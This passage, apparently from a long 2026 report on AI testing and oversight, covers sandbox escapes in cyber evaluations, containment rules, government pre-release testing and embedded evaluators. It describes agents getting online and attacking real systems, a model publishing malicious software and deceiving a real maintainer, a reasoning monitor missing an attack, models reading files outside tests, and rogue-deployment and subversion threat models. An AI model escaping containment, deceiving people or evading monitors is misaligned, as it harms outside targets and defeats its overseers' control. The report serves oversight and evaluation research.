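A properly sealed network would have prevented two of these three incidents. OpenAI intended its network to be sealed, but its agents got out anyway. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

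Testers had good reasons to leave internet access on. A human attacker can look things up or download tools, so a model tested without access may score below what it could do for a criminal. Realistic tests can also reveal behavior that a sealed range would rule out, such as the agent's attempt to deceive a real maintainer in AISI's incident. But that maintainer had not agreed to take part, and AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result.

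A tester can replace the internet with simulated websites and simulated people, but a model may recognise them, as Mythos 5 usually recognised AISI's synthetic records. If a monitor ends the run at the first forbidden step, the tester doesn't learn what the model would have done next. If the prompt clearly forbids contact with outsiders, the test measures whether the model obeys that rule, not what it does without one, and many users would never think to state it.

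These drawbacks are easier to accept in a capability evaluation, where the tester wants to know whether the model can solve the range. To test conduct, testers need some of the conditions that caused the trouble, such as an impossible task and a tempting way around it, but no real targets. It would make sense to run the two kinds of test separately. Anthropic has moved in this direction by adding to its pre-release behaviour tests a faulty challenge that has no permitted solution.

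### The pause and the new rules

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it began its review. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for a shorter time, paused its own. Anthropic also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, for several weeks. Both outside and internal evaluations had resumed by August 31.

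In the meantime Anthropic had built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets online. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation.
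- Before the real runs, the tester has the model try to break out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The tester confirms that each task has a solution.
- The prompt sets out which targets and actions are allowed, and phrases limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run.

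The instruction about wording responds to the tests with Irregular, where a false claim about the internet gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. AISI is making similar changes. Its staff will have to justify internet access each time, and it is building live monitoring and finer network controls. OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, restricted access to the research model and began work with Irregular on a guide to containment.

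Anthropic's rules also give it more influence over how outsiders design their tests. An evaluator who wants to give an unreleased model internet access now has to work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably catch and stop a run that goes out of bounds. This is reasonable after July, but it lets Anthropic refuse the most realistic kind of test.

When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, the new live blocking reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor checks the model's reasoning for sabotage and recklessness after the run. It missed Mythos 5's attack because, based on that reasoning, it classified the environment as simulated. Evaluators therefore have good reason to monitor actions and network traffic as well as reasoning.

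The incidents also affected Anthropic's assessment of the risk from its models. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty.

### The retest of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not led it to expect misconduct this serious. The company had never tried a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. After the incidents, it built a simulation of the challenge during which Mythos 5 had published malicious software. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of the runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, and another new model, Opus 5, did so in about 30%.

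The 80% figure shows that the simulation can reproduce the original failure. Mythos 5 served as the kind of positive control that Kaur recommends. Without it, a lower rate for the new models might only have meant that the simulation was a poor copy.

The comparison is still biased in favour of the newer models. Anthropic chose this scenario because Mythos 5 had failed in it, and a scenario based on Mythos 5.1's worst session might reverse the order. But there is other evidence of improvement. Mythos 5 was also an outlier on broader tests of recklessness and biased reasoning, and Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 had the lowest rates of biased reasoning on a test held out from training. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain the improvement but found no single cause of the original problem.

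The retest measures what a model does once it is in a situation built to tempt it, so the rates don't show how often either model would cause harm in practice. In Anthropic's first review, a model had attacked real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In the retest, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so they might hold back on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had said the same thing while it was on the real internet. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems. If the rate did carry over, ten copies of Mythos 5.1 in this situation would produce about three severely harmful runs.

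These are Anthropic's own figures. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic had also not yet assessed the transcripts of AISI's July incident.

The new model, Mythos 5.1, read files outside its test environment in one of thousands of trials run by another outside partner. The partner searched its earlier records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same test without anyone noticing. The partner rated the episode as borderline and fixed the weakness. Mythos 5.1 had not hidden what it did or changed anything outside the test, and Anthropic doesn't consider the episode evidence of significant misalignment. Opus 5 took the test only after the fix, so nobody knows whether it would have done the same. Outside partners observed two more cases of this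 general kind, which Anthropic considers less concerning but can't describe without a third party's permission.

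## August and September 2026: which government tests first

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without letting UK AISI test it first. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. How much AISI's absence matters depends on what government testers can do that private ones can't.

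### What government testers have and lack

A model's danger depends on what it adds to the tools attackers already have, and states keep some of those tools secret. Testers with security clearance can compare a model's exploits with classified ones, or check its answers about weapons against information that no public benchmark could include. Developers also don't pay government testers, so the testers can't lose a contract by writing a harsh report.

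Developers can still deny government evaluators access to the next model. They give AISI access voluntarily, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. CAISI, the American counterpart, also relies on voluntary agreements, and no law sets out its duties. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that even a budget as large as AISI's might not give CAISI the authority to do its job.

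Government testers also have to follow national policy. Their access can depend on relations between governments, and they may have to stay quiet when a company shuts them out. Private testers can complain publicly and can usually choose which countries' companies they work with.

### The order and the unpublished framework

On June 2, a week before Fable 5's release, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-defence agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified way to measure models' advanced hacking ability and a voluntary framework for working with developers. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order doesn't mention CAISI, but it gives a consulting role to CAISI's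 parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Under the framework, a developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it "to other trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. The order's wording refers to this restricted release, which comes before the public release that some news reports describe. A developer could offer much less than 30 days and still take part. Even the full 30 days contain only about 21 weekdays, roughly the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as a minimum for most tests.

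The order's benchmarks measure one kind of capability and don't cover biological weapons or a model's conduct. The order also doesn't mention tests of safeguards, which Anthropic and the government were fighting over ten days later. CAISI's own agreements with developers are broader. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes their focus as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements of this kind in May.

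The White House says it completed the framework by the August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Three unnamed sources then told Axios there was no plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

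If the benchmark were published, developers could train models on its tasks, and attackers could learn which skills worry the NSA most. These are good reasons to keep it secret, but they apply much less to procedural rules, such as how long officials may keep a model or who sees the results. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the secrecy by early September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

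Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents therefore comes from unnamed people. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes high-security storage for the models, detailed logs of who uses them, and a review by officials from across the administration instead of a single agency. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* cites people who say officials told companies the review would cover only closed models. If that is right, the framework leaves out open models, for which early testing matters most because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

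It is also unclear who runs the tests. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, some administration officials wanted the NSA to do the testing, while others thought that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would get in the way.

### What happens after a bad result

The order doesn't set out what happens after a worrying result. A high score makes a model "covered", which brings more government review, but the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. In practice, the government has used other means. In June, it forced Fable 5 off the market with an export control. Later that month, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

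OpenAI agreed for the short term but wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default", according to the University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. That month CNBC reported, citing two people, that both companies now needed explicit government approval for their lists of early partners. A White House official denied that the government provides "approvals for AI releases" and called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

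The process is voluntary on paper, but a developer thinking of refusing would remember what had happened to Anthropic in June.

### How AISI lost early access

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, has acknowledged that the institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has not explained why. Its launch announcement said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to reach more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". The Financial Times reported that British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. But the Cabinet Office told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release the previous week.

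On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the request to hold back models had come from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) identifies Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models. The official also gave the reason "because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

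A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. The evidence for the request therefore comes from three unnamed people, at least two of them officials, and not from any published document. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the request to apply to the models released on September 22, but neither company confirmed that it had withheld them from AISI.

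The claim that this had always been the policy is plausible only if it means that American agencies test first. AISI tested Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra before their release, all after the June order. If there was a policy of withholding every new model from AISI until release, it was not being enforced.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called it a big win for Britain, but also relied on the Telegraph. The reported obstacle lasted less than three weeks after it became public. It is not established that, by early December,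 AISI had tested another Anthropic model before its release, and permission to share a model doesn't oblige a developer to do so.

### Secrecy and speed against a second opinion

The White House has a reasonable case for putting American agencies first. A model that can find unknown flaws and write exploits is useful to defenders as well as dangerous. The June order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. If the government gets the model first, it can fix its own systems before anyone else has the tool. Each extra organisation that holds a model with its safeguards off also adds a chance of theft or accident. AISI's own July tests, in which agents targeted real people online, show that the risk of accident is real, though the official quoted by Politico did not mention them.

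This is a better argument for a short delay than for leaving AISI out. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to a group of US organisations at launch, so by then many people outside the government had the model. Also giving it to AISI, a government institute with experience of handling such models, would probably have added little risk.

Testing in sequence also saves little time, unless testing in parallel would mean waiting for every tester to agree. Two institutes can test in parallel and let one government decide. If American agencies use their full 30 days and the developer releases the model straight afterwards, the British get no time to test it before release. AISI had only days with earlier Claude models, so even a delay of a week or two could take up its whole testing period. Under the order, American officials could avoid this by treating AISI as one of the "trusted partners" and letting it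 start before the public release. In August it was still unclear whether any foreign government would qualify.

Several testers are more likely than one to find a given flaw. If two teams each had a 60% chance of finding it and worked independently, at least one would find it 84% of the time. AISI and CAISI have worked together for years and probably share some blind spots, so the real gain would be smaller. But AISI found jailbreaks of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that private testers had missed or did not report. Neither case shows that AISI would outperform CAISI, whose results on those models are not public in any detail.

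The loss came at a particularly bad time for Mythos 5.1. Repeating AISI's June sabotage test, in which Mythos 5 had done badly, would have shown whether Anthropic had fixed the problem. Anthropic's own test suggested that the new model was less reckless, but it was a different test, run by the company whose model had failed. If the American framework follows the order, it can't fill the gap, because the order's benchmarks measure hacking ability, not sabotage.

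AISI could still have attacked the public version, Fable 5.1, as a customer, but only with the classifiers running.

### What each institute publishes

AISI's supporters can also point to its openness. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a June 9 Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put the executive order into effect. Members of both parties objected. Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter urging the White House to let CAISI publish its research. Representative Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had been unable to publish its assessments and why it had removed documents about its agreements with companies.

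In November the Associated Press went further and overstated the case, writing that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). NIST has listed several new items since the reported pause, but they are of a particular kind.

| Output since April 2026 | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Results on named American models | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, some of them in developers' system cards | None named on NIST's list |
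| Results on named Chinese models | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 |
| Incidents during testing | A report on its own agents' conduct | Guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents |

So AISI publishes more about the models in dispute, including results that embarrass their developers and AISI itself. CAISI has kept publishing about China's models and about methods. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released on November 24, NIST asks for public comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much a model helps its users. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI, and the centre is now called CAISSI.) Better methods would help testers everywhere, since several of Anthropic's biology trials had no comparison group. But the public can't learn from them how any American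 model performed.

CAISI's smaller budget explains part of the difference. The Associated Press puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, while CNN reported under $15 million and about 30 staff. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. The administration fired the first of two directors this year after only days. The second left after a few months. The Associated Press says he resigned, though Khanna cites reports that the White House ousted both.

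Neither problem explains why CAISI would publish results on Chinese models and not on American ones. A reported White House request fits that pattern better, though a promise of confidentiality to American developers could also explain it. In November two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politicians or the industry mute the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. For now, the public knows about CAISI's favourable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards only because Anthropic chose to repeat it.

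## September to December 2026: outside evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators were gaining access in the same weeks that AISI was losing it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). These are external testers who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon made a similar promise. By early December, METR had finished an eleven-week assessment at Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations, one of which said its access would not be like an employee's.

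### Why evaluators want to be inside

METR's test of Mythos 5.1 shows how much an ordinary outside test can depend on the developer. METR (2026) had ten business days of API access and could read the model's reasoning. But it ran only a few tests of its own and based its assessment mainly on background knowledge and on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. An evaluator in this position may notice that two of the company's figures conflict, but can't check how the company produced them.

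Apollo Research's main argument in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) is that outside testing came too late. Outsiders usually tested the final checkpoint shortly before release, and Apollo argues that such a test could not have caught the failures behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. This seems right, because most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. An outsider who tested only release candidates would not have seen that model.

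Apollo adds that some of the worst dangers come from a company's own use of a model, which can begin long before public release. A misaligned model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. Other dangers depend as much on the company's controls as on the model, including whether its monitors cover every deployment and what staff do when something looks wrong.

An embedded evaluator might not have stopped the attack. OpenAI's own staff had seen several warning signs but misjudged them and let the tests go on, so more access would not have helped them much. An outsider's main advantage would have been having a different job from the on-call team, which had to decide whether a run could continue. An evaluator could have asked why agents were leaving each other messages.

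Charnock and colleagues also see practical benefits. A company can show an evaluator sensitive material on its own premises instead of sending it out. If something goes wrong, people who already know the systems and have signed the contracts can start work immediately.

### METR's trials in the spring

METR had tried parts of the idea before anyone promised it. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. Charnock and colleagues consider this the first embedded assessment at a frontier developer.

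A second project covered more companies in less depth. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw chain of thought for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving.

METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means for one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. METR expected this to change substantially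 within months.

The events of July loosely fit that forecast, since OpenAI's agents soon got around new restrictions. But OpenAI had started those runs itself, so they don't show that agents could set up and sustain a deployment nobody knew about.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. No company had the right to approve or reject the public report, unlike in some of METR's earlier work. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response.

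METR also made large concessions. Any company could leave the project without public notice until that company approved the release of its information. METR disclosed redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some revealing details were removed without a note. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it couldn't firmly defend the claim and the claim wasn't closely tied to its main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

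The right to leave quietly is probably the most damaging of these, because the companies with the worst results have the most reason to use it. If a fifth company had joined the pilot and left, readers would still know only about the four that stayed. METR acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to hold companies firmly to account.

### How an embedded assessment works

Charnock and colleagues recommend that a fuller version start with three subjects: how a company monitors its internal agents, what it prevents those agents from doing, and whether its models stay aligned throughout their development. To assess the monitoring, an evaluator would check that it covers the activity that matters and reliably flags harmful behaviour, then look at how staff handle the flags. An outsider with only API access can't examine how staff handle flags, which is the step that failed at OpenAI before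 the July attack.

Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar work. They could use live systems and internal models, read logs and incident reports, and interview staff or join their message channels. If they asked for more, the company would have to agree or give them a specific reason for refusing. The assessment would run continuously, with a targeted investigation after any serious incident. Until companies can manage that, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic visits whose length can change with the findings.

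Having outsiders work in a company's offices puts trade secrets at risk, because evaluators may see things they did not come to see. The company can vet them, supervise them, keep them away from unrelated work and limit what they take off the premises. Contracts can impose a cooling-off period afterwards and settle in advance what happens if the law compels someone to disclose the findings. But the more closely a company supervises and separates evaluators, the less likely they are to come across a problem that nobody had thought to put in the contract.

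Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company would see it first and could remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but not findings it disliked. The evaluators would state whether any removal affected the conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, and in extreme cases to the government.

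Apollo wants to organise the work around claims that the developer makes and the evaluator tries to confirm or refute. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes four claims about subversion, by which it means a model undermining the controls on itself or its successors:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
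- No model attempted it while the company was using it internally.
- If a model reasoned about it, someone would detect that reasoning.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because a search of internal records that finds no attempts is weak evidence if a model can plan one without leaving readable traces. Showing that something never happened is also very hard. Anthropic's own search in July missed an incident that surfaced only when the company was collecting transcripts for METR. This suggests another benefit of outside investigators, since preparing for their visit can lead a company to recheck its records.

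Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight.

### METR at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR conducted an assessment at Anthropic of how much AI was speeding up the company's development of better AI. This matters for safety because faster improvement leaves less time to test each model, and because people may lose track of research that the models do themselves.

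According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

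That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is probably not real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

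METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right and the overall pace has doubled, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain and thinks other causes contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

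AP (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower because it concerns well-specified tasks, whose answers are easier to check than those of much real research.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, disclose that the redactions existed and describe the important ones. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is sensible in this case, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help others do the same. But the redactions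 also leave readers to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself says could support several interpretations.

As Lorica points out, METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. It therefore mostly analysed data that Anthropic held, and did not run its own experiments on the newest models to measure the acceleration.

The assessment still revealed a discrepancy that an outside test could not have, because noticing it required reading both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor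 above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public wording was not false, but it implied a margin that Anthropic's own numbers did not support.

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. METR thus publicly disagreed with the company whose offices it had been using, on a question that could affect the company's safety obligations.

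### OpenAI's promise and the dismissals

On September 12, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026). Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. These gave the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

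On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated its policies on sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three reject this and say that OpenAI put its own interests ahead of safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI denies that the dismissals had to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

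It isn't clear from the public accounts who is right. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still break a rule about how to do it, and a company can enforce such a rule selectively. Either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an outside evaluator. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. This is a problem for embedded assessments because evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look.

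### The November agreements

OpenAI announced the first phase of its programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors have quite different jobs.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months and examine the four claims about subversion. OpenAI will give the team selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, along with relevant training data, monitoring records and some access to researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's internal monitors.

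Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure used to score a task). Outsiders normally see only the results of such tests.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

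The evaluators say OpenAI can limit what they see and publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can also request the redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, says it can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

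| | Recommended by Charnock and colleagues | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuous | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | The same as staff who do similar work | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews, but no unrestricted access to systems or unreleased models | Selected models, checkpoints, data and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
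| What the company can keep out of the report | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Any non-public information | Confidential information and unconfirmed remarks by staff, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
| Public reports | At least one each quarter | An assessment and a review | Two | One |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table, because the argument for embedding evaluators rests largely on models that the public never gets. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed dangerous behaviour in the internal model it is due to examine, it could not publish the result.

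Transluce will give its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to the committee directly. Transluce will also publish a list of its access requests and OpenAI's answers, and can disclose whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo has similar rights to explain what it could not assess or publish. These rights make it harder for OpenAI to present a limited review as a thorough one, though they don't give readers the evidence.

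All of this came too late to affect the companies' November releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 eleven days after METR's assessment ended, but METR had been studying the company's pace of research, not that model's safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra before Transluce had started and long before Apollo was due to finish.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics said the programme fell well short of what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' tasks were very narrow. She also said that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any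 substantive conversation. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models".

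Ahmad's description can be accurate even if Altman's pledge is unfulfilled. Transluce, which has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI presented the programme as honouring a separate set of commitments, the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He still welcomed the programme as a voluntary step with credible partners. The pilots may grow, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with broader access in early 2027.

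The narrow scope matters more for some questions than for others. An evaluator doesn't need to read anyone's messages to check whether a particular test detects deception, but METR needed a second, larger set of transcripts to establish the scale of the July attack. Investigators who must specify in advance which records they need will mostly find the kinds of problems they expected.

### Staying independent inside

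Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff and hope to return next year may become reluctant to embarrass the company. METR wrote in the *Frontier Risk Report* that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as how hard to resist redactions. It admitted to similar pressure in its July investigation at OpenAI. Its November findings about Anthropic are the best evidence that a close relationship doesn't always silence an evaluator, though nobody outside can tell what a less dependent evaluator would have written.

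Few people can do this work, too. METR's two and a half full-time staff put in roughly 28 person-weeks at Anthropic. If Apollo's team of six works full-time, its four months at OpenAI will come to about 100 person-weeks. That is far more than the three weeks one person spent at Anthropic in March, but the teams are still small for examining systems that run vast numbers of agents. They will have to rely on AI to read most of the records, as METR did when it investigated the July attack.

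The same few groups also work for several competitors. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in risk assessments. This helps METR recognise when one company's practice is unusually weak. But a mistaken assumption at METR could affect assessments across the industry, and each company will worry about what METR staff learn there and take to the next one. Charnock and colleagues recommend using several organisations where necessary, partly because no single team has all the expertise.

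The hardest problem to solve by contract is that the companies can end the arrangement. Charnock and colleagues compare embedded assessment with inspections in nuclear power, banking and meat production, but the law gives inspectors in those industries a right to enter, whereas AI evaluators rely on promises from Amodei and Altman. Expelling evaluators would attract bad publicity, particularly now that they can report refused requests, but a company could more easily let a pilot expire or keep the next one narrow.

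Some legal duties exist, and they don't depend on a chief executive's goodwill. The EU's Code of Practice asks its signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. But an annual audit could consist largely of checking documents, and the requirement doesn't by itself ensure that an evaluator is present when an alert goes off.

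## Who checks the evaluators

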